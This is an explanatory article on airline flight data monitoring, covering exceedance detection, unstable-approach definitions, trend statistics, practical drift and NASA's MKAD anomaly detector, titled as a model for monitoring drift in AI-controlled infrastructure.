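# Flight data monitoring as a model for catching drift in AI-controlled infrastructure

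## What is flight data monitoring, and what is it meant to catch?

Flight data monitoring is the routine analysis of data that aircraft record on ordinary flights, to find and correct hazards before they lead to an accident. Airlines run the programmes themselves, usually from a flight safety office. American airlines call it Flight Operational Quality Assurance, or FOQA. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air transport, calls it flight data analysis.

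Suppose a Boeing 737 landed on time on a clear evening, nobody on board noticed anything unusual, and the crew filed no report. For several seconds of the final approach, though, it descended at 1,150 feet per minute, above the airline's limit of 1,000 for that stage. Sensors measured the descent rate, airspeed, engine temperatures, control positions and many other values. Data buses, the aircraft's shared data lines, carried the readings to a unit that put them into a fixed format and sent them to two recorders.

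The flight data recorder, or "black box", is the recorder that regulators require. Its makers build it to survive a crash so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. It typically keeps the last 25 hours of data, so on an airliner that flies ten hours a day, it overwrites the data from an uneventful flight within three days. The 25-hour figure comes from a 1997 study by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. That study forms the core of Flight Safety Digest's *Aviation Safety* (1998).

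Airlines fit a quick access recorder, which does not have to survive a crash, because their staff can get the data out easily and it holds far more than the crash recorder. Some models store over 2,000 measured quantities, or parameters, at much higher sampling rates than the crash recorder, according to *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), a guidance circular from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An airline may also use crash recorder data in its monitoring programme, so the choice of recorder matters less than reading the data routinely. Investigators read a single recording because something went wrong, whereas monitoring analysts read all the recordings they can get, nearly all of them from flights on which nothing went wrong.

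The data then have to reach the analysts. In 2004 a mechanic usually removed a disk or memory card during an overnight stop and someone posted it, and the FAA counted this transfer among the most laborious and costly parts of a programme. *Flight Data Analysis Programmes (FDAP) for air transport operations* (2025), from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority, describes newer systems that send the data by wireless link. On the ground, software uses a data map for each type of aircraft to turn raw binary code into feet, knots and degrees. It flags an exceedance whenever a value stays beyond the airline's chosen limit for a set time in a given phase of flight, and it flags the 737's descent as one. An analyst checks that the exceedance is genuine without seeing who flew the aircraft. Only a gatekeeper, typically a captain chosen by the pilots' union, can link the recording to its crew.

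The FAA found aggregate data more useful than the detailed record of a single flight for tracing the causes of systemic problems. For example, an analyst might group the highest descent rates below 2,000 feet by airport and by aircraft type. If every type descends fast at one airport, the approach procedure there is the likely cause. If one type descends fast at every airport, the analyst looks at that aircraft and how its crews are trained to fly it. The finding then goes to whoever can act on it. GAO described an airline whose training managers reconsidered how much weight to give visual and instrument flying after the airline found more exceedances in visual flying.

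### Drift, and why accidents reveal it late

Monitoring can expose a worn engine or a badly designed landing approach. It can also expose a gradual change in how people do their work, which is harder to see from inside an organisation.

Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, called this change practical drift and defined it as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) explains how American fighter pilots shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. In Snook's account, each unit involved had adapted the common rules to its own daily work. This did no visible harm until the units had to work together, each assuming that the others still followed the original rules.

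ICAO adopted the idea in its *Safety Management Manual* (2018). Designers assume that the technology will be available, that trained and motivated staff will operate it as intended, and that everyone will follow procedures. Once the system is in service, equipment behaves unexpectedly, a procedure proves unworkable in some conditions, and resources run short. People keep the system going with workarounds that may bypass a safeguard. ICAO repeats Snook's view that such drift is inevitable however careful the design, and adds that the sooner an organisation notices it, the more easily it can intervene.

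For example, an airline's rules might tell crews to abandon a landing if the aircraft is still too fast at a certain height. One evening a crew is slightly too fast, but the runway is long and dry, so the captain continues and lands safely. Other crews do the same. After a year, crews at that airport routinely continue when they are slightly too fast, and a new first officer learns this as normal, although no one has decided to accept more risk.

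In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) described work as movement within a space with three boundaries, beyond which lie economic failure, an unacceptable workload and the loss of safe control. People constantly try small variations in how they do a job, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules. Management pushes work away from economic failure, and workers move away from excessive effort. Work is therefore likely to migrate systematically towards the boundary of safe control.

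Safeguards can make the migration harder to see. When a system has several layers of defence, breaching one has no immediate effect, so the breach may go unnoticed. How close one person's work is to danger then depends on which other layers colleagues elsewhere have already weakened. Rasmussen illustrated this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for loading, passenger numbers, schedules and docking had each made savings that looked sensible to them, but none of them could see how those savings combined.

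Rasmussen drew this picture largely from investigations of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, which leave out organisations that drifted without harm or corrected themselves in time. A later paper, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift towards the boundary in a computer simulation. Because theשimulation has Rasmussen's pressures built in, it tests whether his argument is coherent but cannot show how often real airlines behave this way. The picture is therefore best taken as a reason to look for drift, for example in recorded flights.

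Rasmussen held that people practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike simply by working to rule. He thought many violations were reasonable given the workload, so a departure from procedure doesn't necessarily bring an accident closer. He wanted managers to spend less effort on fighting deviations from a planned path and more on making the real boundary visible to the people working near it. Some of an airline's limits reflect what the aircraft can physically withstand, while others reflect company procedure and may sit well inside that boundary.

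Accidents are so rare that accident statistics are a poor guide to changes in an airline's risk. In the 1990s, an FAA contractor used a loss rate of two aircraft per million departures in a cost estimate. At that rate, an airline with 100,000 flights a year would expect one loss every five years and have about an 82 per cent chance of getting through any given year without one. If its risk doubled, that chance would fall only to about 67 per cent, so the airline would probably still have a clean record for the year, and its managers would have no reason to suspect anything.

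If 2 per cent of the same airline's approaches exceed the limit for descent rate, analysts will see about 167 fast descents a month, give or take 13 or so by chance. A doubling to 333 would stand out within the first month. This makes frequent, harmless events attractive to monitor when accidents almost never happen. But the count is useful only if fast descents have some connection with accidents, which counting them cannot establish.

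Without such a measure, drift tends to be discovered through accidents. *Procedural Drift* (Baron, 2018) describes the 2003 crash of an Air Midwest commuter aircraft at Charlotte, North Carolina, which killed all 21 people on board. The aircraft was overloaded and tail-heavy, and a mechanic had misrigged the elevator, which controls pitch, after skipping steps he thought unnecessary. Baron, a safety consultant, argues that much drift of this kind goes unnoticed and that organisations often learn of it only after an accident.

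### From early trials to an international rule

Flight data monitoring began with recorders meant for accident investigation. In 1958 the US Civil Aeronautics Administration made flight recorders mandatory. The first models recorded only time, airspeed, heading, altitude, vertical acceleration and the timing of radio transmissions. Some airlines soon began to read the recordings from routine flights as well. Flight Safety Digest's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004) credits British Airways (then still its predecessor companies) and TAP Air Portugal with pioneering this in the early 1960s. At first the airlines mainly checked the condition of the aircraft, and later they also looked at how crews flew them.

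American airlines were slow to follow. The Flight Safety Foundation, the non-profit that published the *Digest*, campaigned for the practice from 1989. It held a workshop in Taiwan that year and another in Washington in April 1990, which drew more than a hundred people from 17 countries. In a study it completed for the FAA in 1993, the Foundation coined the term FOQA, found about 25 airlines worldwide with such programmes, and urged US carriers to start their own.

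The FAA began a three-year, $5.5 million trial in July 1995. It bought quick access recorders for 15 Boeing 737s at each of three airlines, Continental, United and US Airways, and Alaska Airlines qualified for equipment in 1998. The FAA's contractor estimated that a programme for a fleet of 50 aircraft would cost about $760,000 a year and save $1.65 million, nearly all of it from fuel and engine maintenance. Avoided accidents contributed only $165,000, and the contractor had assumed that a programme would cut accident costs by 1 per cent, so the estimate is not evidence that it would. Despite the projected savings, GAO found that airlines and pilots held back, mainly because they feared who else might use the data.

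The practice spread faster elsewhere. By September 2002, about 70 airlines worldwide had working programmes and another 50 were preparing them. The FAA's circular of April 2004 gave US airlines their fullest guidance so far on how to set up a programme and obtain legal protection for its data. By then, the United States and the rest of the world were diverging on whether to require airlines to have a programme.

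From 1 January 2005, ICAO standards required a flight data monitoring programme for aeroplanes with a certificated take-off weight above 27,000 kg, which includes large passenger jets. European aviation authorities applied the same threshold from the same date. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has since issued a decision, in *Regular update of the air operations rules*, with the stated aim of making these programmes more effective.

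Under ICAO's *Amendment 49 to Annex 6 Part I Related to FDAP* (2024), the international requirement for flight data monitoring extends to smaller aeroplanes, those above 15,000 kg with more than 19 passenger seats, if they receive their first certificate of airworthiness on or after 1 January 2027. For older aircraft between 15,000 and 27,000 kg, a programme is only recommended. An ICAO standard does not bind a state that has formally notified a difference from it, so an airline's obligations depend on national law. Australia, for example, requires operators of certain aircraft to have monitoring.

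Flight data monitoring remains voluntary in the United States. During the trial, the FAA's project manager, Thomas Longridge, argued that a mandate would stifle innovation, meet resistance from airlines and pilots, and probably produce minimal compliance. An American operator needs FAA approval for its programme only if it wants protection against the use of its data in enforcement. In a 2026 paperwork filing, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*, the FAA counted 57 operators with programmes and four awaiting approval, and expected 69 programmes within three years. Operators may send data to ASIAS, a national programme that pools safety information from many airlines.

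### Measure, diagnose, correct, measure again

The routine is much the same everywhere, whatever the legal position. Analysts measure what aircraft do, find out why a pattern has appeared, arrange a correction, and measure again to see whether it worked.

GAO recorded a case in which an airline's data confirmed that aircraft exceeded its descent-rate limit significantly more often on the approach to one runway at a US airport than at other runways. The data didn't show whether crews were flying carelessly or something about the location was forcing them to descend too fast. The airline investigated and concluded that the air traffic control procedure required a steeper final descent than usual, so retraining the pilots would have been the wrong remedy. The airline took its findings to FAA managers, who had the approach changed. Continuing to count exceedances at that runway could then show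 whether the change was enough.

Data from the fleet's ordinary flights help analysts diagnose an event. If an aircraft scrapes its tail on landing, for example, CASA suggests comparing that landing with the rest of the fleet's. If many others look almost the same, the scrape is a symptom of a common handling habit, and the airline should look at its training before it looks at one pilot. Recorded data show what the aircraft did but seldom why, so analysts also use written crew reports and, if the gatekeeper agrees, a conversation with the pilots concerned.

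The second measurement is easy to neglect because a problem can seem solved once a new procedure or training course is in place. The FAA expects operators to make it. Those with approved programmes review their trends with the agency at least every quarter, and if a problem persists after a correction, they must re-examine its root cause.

Rasmussen described safety management as a feedback loop and warned that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". An airline's measuring channel is the flight recorder. It captures any fast descent, but it has no parameter for a step that a mechanic skipped in the hangar. That kind of drift shows up in the data only if it changes how the aircraft flies or how its systems run.

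## How does a recorded flight become an exceedance and a trend?

A flight recorder stores binary code, from which a safety manager may want to learn whether unstable approaches have become more common since the spring. An approach to landing is unstable if speed, descent rate, flight path, thrust or configuration (the setting of flaps, landing gear and speed brakes) is outside set limits below a set height. To calculate the rate of unstable approaches, analysts decide which readings to trust, where the approach begins, what speed counts as too fast, how long the excess speed must last and what to divide the total by. Because these decisions affect the rate, two airlines that fly equally well can report quite different rates, and so can one airline before and after it changes its software.

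### Cleaning the data and finding the approach

Decoded values can still be wrong. EOFDM's *Flight Data Monitoring Analysis Techniques and Principles* (2021), a guide from a voluntary forum of European operators, lists the usual faults. A reading may jump briefly to an absurd value, freeze partway through the flight, be off by a constant amount, or be wrong throughout because a system has failed. Correct data can also be misread. A zero from the air-ground switch means "on the ground" on some aircraft and "airborne" on others, and "flap position" may refer to the pilot's lever or to the flaps themselves.

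Equipment faults can create false events or hide real ones. UK CAA's *Flight Data Monitoring* (2013), the British regulator's handbook, describes accelerometers that stick and read 1.3 g at rest instead of 1.0 g, the normal pull of gravity. An aircraft with that fault seems to land harder than it does, and someone will probably notice. The handbook also describes a unit that smoothed out rapid changes in acceleration before they reached the recorder. This removed the short peaks that analysts use to recognise a hard landing, so there were no odd events to investigate.

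Analysts look for such faults by comparing physically related readings. A level turn at 30 degrees of bank should produce 1.15 g, and one at 45 degrees about 1.4 g. When the nose rises for take-off, the elevator should have moved, the g reading should increase and the air-ground switch should soon change. Sampling rate also matters, because a system that records a value every four seconds can miss a short peak.

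The software then divides the recording into phases such as take-off, climb, approach and taxi. Software that detects a flight only once the aircraft is airborne will miss rejected take-offs. If it uses ground speed alone to mark the start of taxiing, it will mark the wrong moment when an aircraft leaves the runway by a high-speed exit.

The software also needs a reliable height to find the final part of an approach. A radio altimeter measures the distance to whatever is directly below. EOFDM reproduces a recording in which that distance drops abruptly as a helicopter crosses the edge of an offshore platform. A descent rate calculated from those readings would falsely show the helicopter descending rapidly.

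### Why a limit needs a value, a duration and a height band

An airliner on a standard three-degree glide path at 140 knots descends at about 740 feet per minute. Descending at 1,500 feet per minute, about twice that rate, is ordinary at 8,000 feet, but at 500 feet it puts the aircraft 20 seconds from the ground. A limit on descent rate therefore has to specify the heights at which it applies.

It also needs a duration, which EOFDM calls the confirmation time. Without one, a single false reading or a gust would count as an exceedance. A three-second requirement removes most of these, and an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute loses 75 feet in that time. But the requirement also excludes a two-second drop at 2,500 feet per minute, in which the aircraft would lose 83 feet.

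If neither the flight manual nor the airline's procedures gives a limit, analysts can look at how the values are distributed across ordinary flights. Most triggers, according to CASA, combine several conditions, and the software can apply different rules at different airports, for example where aircraft approach more steeply to reduce noise. CASA also advises airlines to leave some margin between normal flying and the trigger. Otherwise, crews may start flying to avoid exceedances instead of following the procedures.

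ASIAS, the American programme that pools airlines' data, needed a definition of an unstable approach that all its members could use. Its analysts and 22 airlines agreed on a set of criteria, which *Common Cause* (Rosenkrans, 2009) published for approaches below 500 feet. By 2022 the programme was using a different definition, set out in a presentation to ICAO's safety group for the Americas. The newer definition covers two height bands, 1,000 to 500 feet and below 500 feet, and has a "standard" and an "egregious" level. An approach must exceed at least three criteria to count as unstable.

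In the table below, VREF is the reference landing speed, N1 is a measure of engine speed, and a dot is one mark on the cockpit scale that shows deviation from the landing beam.

| Measure | 2009, below 500 feet | 2022, standard | 2022, egregious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent rate | Over 1,500 ft/min for 3 seconds | Over 1,000 ft/min | Over 1,500 ft/min |
| High speed | Over VREF + 30 knots for 3 seconds | Over VREF + 20 knots | Over VREF + 35 knots |
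| Low speed | Below VREF for 3 seconds | Below VREF | 3 knots below VREF |
| Vertical path | Over 1 dot high or low for 5 seconds | Over 1 dot | Over 2 dots |
| Sideways path | Over 1 dot off for 5 seconds | Over 1 dot | Over 2 dots |
| Thrust | N1 averages under 35% for 5 seconds | N1 under 35% | Below the approach power limit |
| Flaps | Move by over 2 degrees | Move by over 2 degrees | Move below 300 feet |
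| Landing gear | Not down and locked | Any late extension | Late, below 1,000 feet |
| Terrain warning | Not listed | Any | Below 1,000 feet |
| Speed brakes | Not listed | Any use | No separate level |
| Pitch, roll or yaw | Not listed | Unstable | No separate level |

If one failed criterion is enough under the 2009 list, an approach is unstable when the aircraft descends at 1,600 feet per minute for four seconds at 400 feet, even with everything else within limits. The same approach is not unstable under the 2022 definition, because it exceeds only one limit. An aircraft that is 25 knots above VREF and descending at 1,200 feet per minute with its speed brakes out meets every criterion on the 2009 list but is unstable under the 2022 definition.

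The number of criteria an approach must fail to be counted can matter more than the limits themselves. The 2009 list has nine criteria, counting high and low deviations separately. Suppose crews failed each one independently on 1 per cent of approaches. Out of 10,000 approaches, about 865 would fail at least one criterion, and only about one would fail three or more. The gap would be smaller in practice because failures tend to occur together, as when a crew that is too high reduces thrust and descends faster, but it could still be large enough to obscure any change in how crews fly.

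The FAA warns that trends lose much of their value when they mix events captured under old and new definitions. Oman's CAA expects airlines to document and approve each change of definition or threshold (*Flight Data Monitoring Programme (FDMP FOQA) Manual Compliance Checklist*, 2026). An airline can make a trend consistent again by applying the new definition to its old recordings, but only if it has kept them. The UK CAA notes that airlines traditionally destroyed their data after a set period.

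Michael Basehore, who managed ASIAS at the FAA, told Rosenkrans that the programme's criteria for analysis after the flight differ from those that airlines use in operation. An approach can therefore pass the crew's checks and still be counted as unstable in the ASIAS statistics.

### One alarm, several hazards

A stall warning alerts pilots that the wing may be close to losing lift. Crews who receive one may be in very different kinds of trouble. The ASIAS definitions in the ICAO presentation sort stall warnings of two seconds or longer into four classes instead of treating them all as the same event.

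One class of stall warning covers speed that decays without the crew noticing. Before the warning, airspeed falls by 4 to 120 knots a minute while the wing meets the air at an increasingly steep angle. A second class covers manoeuvring near the limits of the aircraft's performance, with signs such as a steep bank at steady speed or a flap movement in the previous 15 seconds. A third covers warnings that suggest no imminent stall, including those in windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. The fourth covers slow recoveries, for example when more than six seconds pass between the start of the first warning and the end of the last. A warning can belong to this class and to one of the others.

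The remedies also differ. To reduce unnoticed speed decay, an airline would examine how crews monitor their instruments, while a cluster of windshear warnings would lead it to examine weather information or a particular airport. If an airline has 10 warnings from speed decay and 50 from windshear one year, then 20 and 40 the next, the total stays at 60 even though warnings from unnoticed speed decay have doubled.

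ASIAS similarly counts any bank above 45 degrees that lasts at least two seconds, and separately identifies those in which the pilot or the automation commanded a further roll in the same direction, taking the bank to 50 degrees or more. Turbulence can cause a steep bank, but a command that makes it steeper suggests that the pilot was disoriented or the automation was behaving unexpectedly.

### Grading severity and discarding false events

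After the software finds an event, it grades the event's severity. The simplest method is to set a second limit beyond the first. In an example from the FAA, an airline counts every bank above 45 degrees but considers contacting the crew, through the gatekeeper, when the bank reaches 60 degrees.

EOFDM suggests a scale based on how many safeguards remain. Level 0 is a departure from procedure, such as descending slightly too fast for a short time. At level 1 the aircraft has approached or passed a main safeguard, and its terrain warning system may have announced "sink rate". At level 2 only the final barrier is left, and the warning is "pull up". At level 3 the dangerous state has occurred, such as a near collision with the ground.

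EOFDM grades unstable approaches by how late they become stable. If an airline requires stability by 1,000 feet, an approach that becomes stable above 900 feet is level 0, above 750 feet is level 1, above 500 feet is level 2, and any later is level 3. An aircraft that stays 22 knots too fast all the way to the runway would therefore get the worst grade. The 2022 ASIAS definition instead measures the size of the deviation, and 22 knots exceeds only its standard limit.

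Neither grade measures risk. A landing can be much too fast on a runway far longer than the aircraft needs. The American business aviation association, NBAA, describes an operator whose data showed nine approaches in four months that were more than one dot below the glide path in the last 200 feet. One pilot, with 38 years' experience, had flown seven of them. He couldn't explain it until he briefed an approach to his home airfield a few days later. In clear weather he habitually switched from the electronic glide path to the guidance lights beside the runway at about 500 feet, and at that airfield the two paths differed by slightly more than a dot. He and the gatekeeper agreed that the aircraft had never been unsafe, but that he should follow the electronic path to touchdown in future.

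Those nine exceedances were genuine, but others are false even when every sensor works. The FAA gives the example of an aircraft that lines up with one runway and then sidesteps, as planned, to land on a parallel one. The software detects a large sideways deviation from the first runway's beam, and an analyst has to mark the event as invalid. The UK CAA recommends keeping invalid events in the database, marked as such, because they help analysts improve the detection rules.

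False warnings can be hazardous. If the terrain warning system repeatedly sounds at an airport where no terrain threatens the aircraft, crews may start to ignore it. An analyst should exclude these alerts from the count of close encounters with the ground, but counting them separately is still useful.

Reviewing the events that the software detects does not reveal the ones it missed. EOFDM advises airlines to test a new rule before using it, first on flights where they know the event occurred, and then on a week or a month of ordinary flights to count the false events. Once the rule is in use, pilots' written reports become the main check. If a captain reports a hard landing that the software did not detect, either the rule or the data may be at fault.

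### From a count to a rate

An airline that flies more will have more unstable approaches even if its crews fly no worse. Analysts therefore divide the number of valid events by the number of occasions on which one could have happened. They divide unstable approaches by total approaches, counting two for a flight that abandons its first attempt to land and succeeds on its second. For turbulence, dividing by hours in the air makes more sense.

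An airline should calculate its exceedance rate using only the flights it analysed. Suppose it flew 10,000 approaches, 3 per cent of them unstable, but faulty recorders lost the data from 2,000. Analysts would find about 240 unstable approaches among the remaining 8,000, which is still 3 per cent. If they divided by all 10,000, the rate would seem to have dropped to 2.4 per cent, and managers might wrongly conclude that the crews had improved.

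They also need to decide what counts as one event. In January 2021, a Boeing 737 exceeded the permitted descent rate four times in the last 500 feet of a single approach to Exeter, England, then landed hard enough to cause extensive damage. A "sink rate" alert accompanied all but the first exceedance, according to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2022). An analyst could record four exceedances or one unstable approach. Either is reasonable, but a rate of events per approach can mislead if one bad approach counts as four events and another counts as one.

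Small differences like these make it hard to compare airlines. When Southwest Airlines received its first ASIAS benchmarks in 2009, its safety staff told Rosenkrans they were still checking whether both sides were measuring the same thing on the same flights. Even counting terrain warnings was difficult, because different aircraft systems had different data problems.

### Telling a rise from chance

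Suppose an airline makes 10,000 approaches a month, and each has a 3 per cent chance of being unstable, independently of the others. The airline should expect 300 unstable approaches a month, but the number will vary by chance. Its standard deviation is √(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of approaches and p is the probability that each is unstable, which gives about 17 here. Roughly two months in three will have between 283 and 317 unstable approaches, and about 95 per cent will have between 266 and 334.

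Suppose the true rate rises to 3.3 per cent, a tenth more than before. The airline should expect 330 a month, still inside the normal range, and more than one month in five would fall below 317. But the expected excess grows in proportion to the number of approaches, while the scatter grows only with the square root of that number.

| Period | Approaches | Expected at 3% | Standard deviation | Expected at 3.3% | Excess, in standard deviations |
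|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10,000 | 300 | 17 | 330 | 1.8 |
| 3 months | 30,000 | 900 | 30 | 990 | 3.0 |
| 12 months | 120,000 | 3,600 | 59 | 3,960 | 6.1 |

After a year, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The table assumes that the airline knows its old rate exactly. If it has only the previous year's count for comparison, that count also varies by chance, and the difference shrinks to about 4.2 standard deviations, which is still clear.

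Real approaches are not independent, however. A week of storms can destabilize hundreds of them, so monthly counts usually vary more than the formula predicts. If the standard deviation were 30 instead of 17, the excess after a year would be about 3.5 standard deviations. Bad weather is also seasonal, so it makes sense to compare January with the previous January.

Airlines can avoid the independence assumption by measuring the scatter in their own past data. EOFDM describes a control chart with a target line, usually the historical average, and warning lines one, two and three standard deviations above it. Analysts investigate when one point falls above the highest line or two in a row fall above the middle one. The UK CAA suggests that analysts should usually wait until a trend has lasted at least eight periods, such as quarters, before relying on it.

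An airline that follows many charts will get false alarms. If it tracks 50 types of event and each has about a 2 per cent chance of passing its two-deviation line in a normal month, roughly one will pass its line every month. This is a reason to require two points in a row past the line before raising an alarm.

EOFDM recommends recalculating the chart's target and warning lines for each new period from the average and scatter of the previous one. This keeps the chart up to date, but it also lets the standard move with the behaviour it is supposed to check. If the rate of unstable approaches started at 3 per cent and grew by 3 per cent of its own value each year, it would reach about 4 per cent in ten years, and each year's chart would start from the level the drift had already reached. An airline looking for practical drift should also keep a fixed baseline.

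Rare events are much harder to track. If something happens on one approach in 10,000, the same airline expects one case a month. The airline would need about nine million approaches, or 75 years of flying, for a 10% rise in that rate to stand out by three standard deviations. Airlines can shorten the wait by pooling their data.

### What an overall rate can conceal

The calculation can show that a rate has really changed, but not that crews are flying differently. Suppose that the airline makes 9,000 of its 10,000 monthly approaches to easy runways, where 2.5 per cent are unstable, and 1,000 to difficult ones, where 7.5 per cent are. It then has 225 unstable approaches at the easy runways and 75 at the difficult ones, an overall rate of 3 per cent. The next summer it moves 600 approaches a month from easy runways to difficult ones. Crews fly no differently at any runway, but the counts are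 now 210 and 120, and the overall rate rises to 3.3 per cent.

A change of routes can also hide a real problem. If the airline cut its difficult approaches to 400 a month while the rate at the easy runways rose from 2.5 to 2.8 per cent, its total would stay very close to 300.

A real airline missed a pattern like this at Bristol. In October 2010, a Boeing 767 landed hard on Runway 09 there after an approach in rain and turbulence, and suffered significant structural damage. AAIB's *Boeing 767-324, G-OOBK* (2012) found that flight data monitoring had not identified a high rate of hard landings on that runway. UK CAA explains that the operator had compared airports, and Bristol had not stood out. The operator had not compared individual runways or set a rate of hard landings above which it would act.

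*How bad is Bristol's Runway 09?*, a thread on a pilots' forum, quotes the investigators' figures. The airport had seven hard landings in 2,855 arrivals, or one in 408. When analysts separated the runways, they found six hard landings in 709 arrivals on Runway 09, or one in 118, and a single hard landing in the other 2,146 or so arrivals. Six is a small number, but if the risk had been equal on both runways, Runway 09 should have had fewer than two of the seven.

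Dividing the data more finely leaves fewer flights in each group, and with enough runways, aircraft types and months, some combination will look alarming by chance. The UK CAA recommends comparing runways routinely because there is good reason to expect them to differ in slope, length, surrounding terrain and wind.

Equipment can also change the exceedance rate. An airline might replace older aircraft with new ones whose recorders sample acceleration more often and so record higher peaks on landing. Two aircraft of the same model may give different results if their engines or data formats differ, and EOFDM advises testing each rule on every data format in the fleet.

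Sometimes the cause is a decision made at head office. At one operator described by NBAA, crews had extended the flaps 12 times in a year while above about 20,000 feet, and 10 of those cases involved the same airport. The company had been loading extra fuel on flights to that airport so it could buy less on arrival. Controllers often told these heavier aircraft to slow down, and crews extended the flaps to stay safely above stalling speed. When the company reduced the extra fuel, the number of cases fell significantly.

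Finally, the rate may stay the same while the events get worse. If there were 300 unstable approaches in March, 10 of them level 2 or 3, and 300 in September, 30 of them level 2 or 3, a chart of the total would be flat. EOFDM recommends plotting each severity level as a separate band or combining the levels into a weighted score. A score is easier to follow, but how it moves depends on the weights, and nothing in the data determines how many slight deviations should equal one serious one.

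### Measurements from every flight

An exceedance count leaves out most of the recorded data. If the limit for descent rate is 1,000 feet per minute, neither an approach that peaked at 990 nor one that peaked at 700 is counted. Many airlines therefore also store selected values from every flight, including those that exceeded no limit. UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* lists this among the techniques a programme should use and describes its purpose as defining normal practice.

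The FAA uses the term "routine operational measurement" for values such as the highest speed on final approach, the speed at a fixed height, or the force at touchdown. An airline might also keep the aircraft's weight, the flap setting, the temperature, and how far along the runway the wheels touched down. Analysts can then check, for example, whether crews land too far along short runways, even if they hadn't defined an exceedance for it in advance.

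Averaging a measurement from every approach can reveal a small change sooner than counting exceedances does. Suppose that the highest descent rate on each approach below 500 feet averages 700 feet per minute, with a standard deviation of 160, and that the values follow a normal, bell-shaped curve. About 3.0 per cent of approaches will then exceed 1,000 feet per minute. If every approach became 6 feet per minute faster, the exceedance rate would rise to 3.3 per cent, the same change that was hard to detect by counting exceedances in a month of 10,000 approaches. But the average of 10,000 measurements has a standard error of only 1.6 feet per minute. A shift of 6 is nearly four times that, so it would stand out in the first month.

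This works because the whole fleet changed together. If 50 approaches became much more dangerous and the other 9,950 stayed the same, the average would barely change, but a count of severe exceedances might reveal the problem. The average can also stay the same while the spread widens. If the standard deviation in the example grew from 160 to 200, the average would remain 700, but the share above 1,000 feet per minute would more than double, to 6.7 per cent. Analysts therefore need to look at the whole distribution.

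The shape of a distribution can suggest where to look next. The UK CAA gives an example of about 3,000 landings by captains and 3,000 by first officers. The forces at touchdown do not fit a bell curve when plotted together. The captains' landings average 1.55 g with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the first officers' average 1.75 g with a standard deviation of about 0.20. If each group followed its own bell curve, almost none of the captains' landings would exceed 2.1 g, while 3.8 per cent of the first officers' would. If an airline gave first officers 60 per cent of the landings instead of half, its overall rate of landings above 2.1 g would rise from 1.9 to 2.3 per cent, although neither group had changed how it landed.

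Analysts can also use measurements to estimate the chance of something that has never happened to their airline. EOFDM gives the example of an operator that has never recorded a landing above 3.0 g and wants to know how likely one is. The operator can fit a curve to the data from all its landings and use the curve's tail to estimate the probability. A normal curve would be a poor choice because its tails are thin, so the operator could grossly underestimate the danger. EOFDM suggests alternatives such as the generalised extreme value distribution, which statisticians designed for rare maxima. This still assumes that the hardest landings are extreme versions of ordinary ones. If they have a separate cause, such as windshear just above the runway, data from thousands of gentle landings may be of little use in estimating how likely they are.

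## What do fixed limits miss, and can learned detectors find it?

An exceedance rule can detect only the dangers its author anticipated. Storing measurements from every flight gives analysts more data, but they still have to decide which values to keep and which to plot against each other. John Hansman, an aeronautics professor at MIT, told MIT News that analysts who choose their parameters in advance may miss information that would make flying safer.

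Some of that information lies in combinations of values that are each within limits. Heavy aircraft usually take off with more engine power than light ones. Suppose weight and power have a correlation of 0.9, and one aircraft is 1.5 standard deviations lighter than average but uses 1.5 standard deviations more power than average. Neither value is unusual, since about one flight in 15 is at least that light and about one in 15 uses at least that much power. But the gap between the two standardised values has a standard deviation of only √(2 − 2 × 0.9), or about 0.45. This flight's gap is 3, about 6.7 times that. An analyst could write a rule for this pair, but 60 parameters make 1,770 pairs, and some hazards involve more than two parameters.

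The order of events can matter too. In *Discovering Anomalous Aviation Safety Events using Scalable Data Mining Algorithms*, Matthews, Das and colleagues describe a landing approach in which the crew repeatedly selected the autopilot's altitude mode. The aircraft was too far from the chosen altitude, so the autopilot reverted each time to its vertical speed mode. The crew eventually disconnected the autopilot, levelled off by hand and reset the flight director, which displays steering guidance. Experts saw this as possible mode confusion, in which pilots lose track of what the automation is doing. A limit on speed or descent rate could easily miss this sequence.

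The researchers, most of them at NASA, found this flight with an anomaly detector. Such software builds a statistical model of ordinary flights and flags the ones that fit it badly, instead of checking each flight against a list of limits.

### MKAD: scoring how alike two flights are

NASA's Multiple Kernel Anomaly Detection (MKAD) starts by comparing flights in pairs. It does this with kernels, functions that score how similar two things are, here from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). *Multiple Kernel Learning for Heterogeneous Anomaly Detection* (Das, Matthews and colleagues, 2010) uses one kernel for switch positions and another for continuous readings such as speed.

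For the switches, the software lists every change in order. One crew might set flaps to 10 degrees, lower the landing gear, set flaps to 20 degrees and then set full flaps. The software finds the longest series of actions that both flights share in the same order, ignoring anything in between. The similarity score is the length of that series divided by the square root of the product of the two lists' lengths. If a second crew lowers the gear first but keeps the other actions in the same order, the two flights share three actions out of four and score 0.75.

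The software divides each continuous reading into short windows and replaces each window's average with one of ten letters, ordered from lowest to highest. A descent becomes a string of letters, which the software compares the same way it compares the switches. *Semi-Markov Switching Vector Autoregressive Model-based Anomaly Detection in Aviation Systems* (2016) explains that analysts can change the length of the windows to look for brief or lasting patterns. MKAD then averages the two scores, so two flights that score 0.75 for switches and 0.95 for continuous readings have an overall similarity of 0.85.

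Finally, a method called a one-class support vector machine uses these scores to draw a boundary around most of the training flights. MKAD flags any flight outside the boundary and ranks the flagged flights by how far outside they fall. The researchers allowed up to a tenth of the training flights to fall outside.

In a first test on artificial data, MKAD found all 12 planted faults, such as missing, extra or misordered switch changes. The second test used a year of landings by one type of jet on a single runway, from a US regional airline. After bad recordings were removed, about 2,500 flights remained, and MKAD flagged 227 of them. It flagged 19 for their switches, 94 for their continuous readings and 114 for both.

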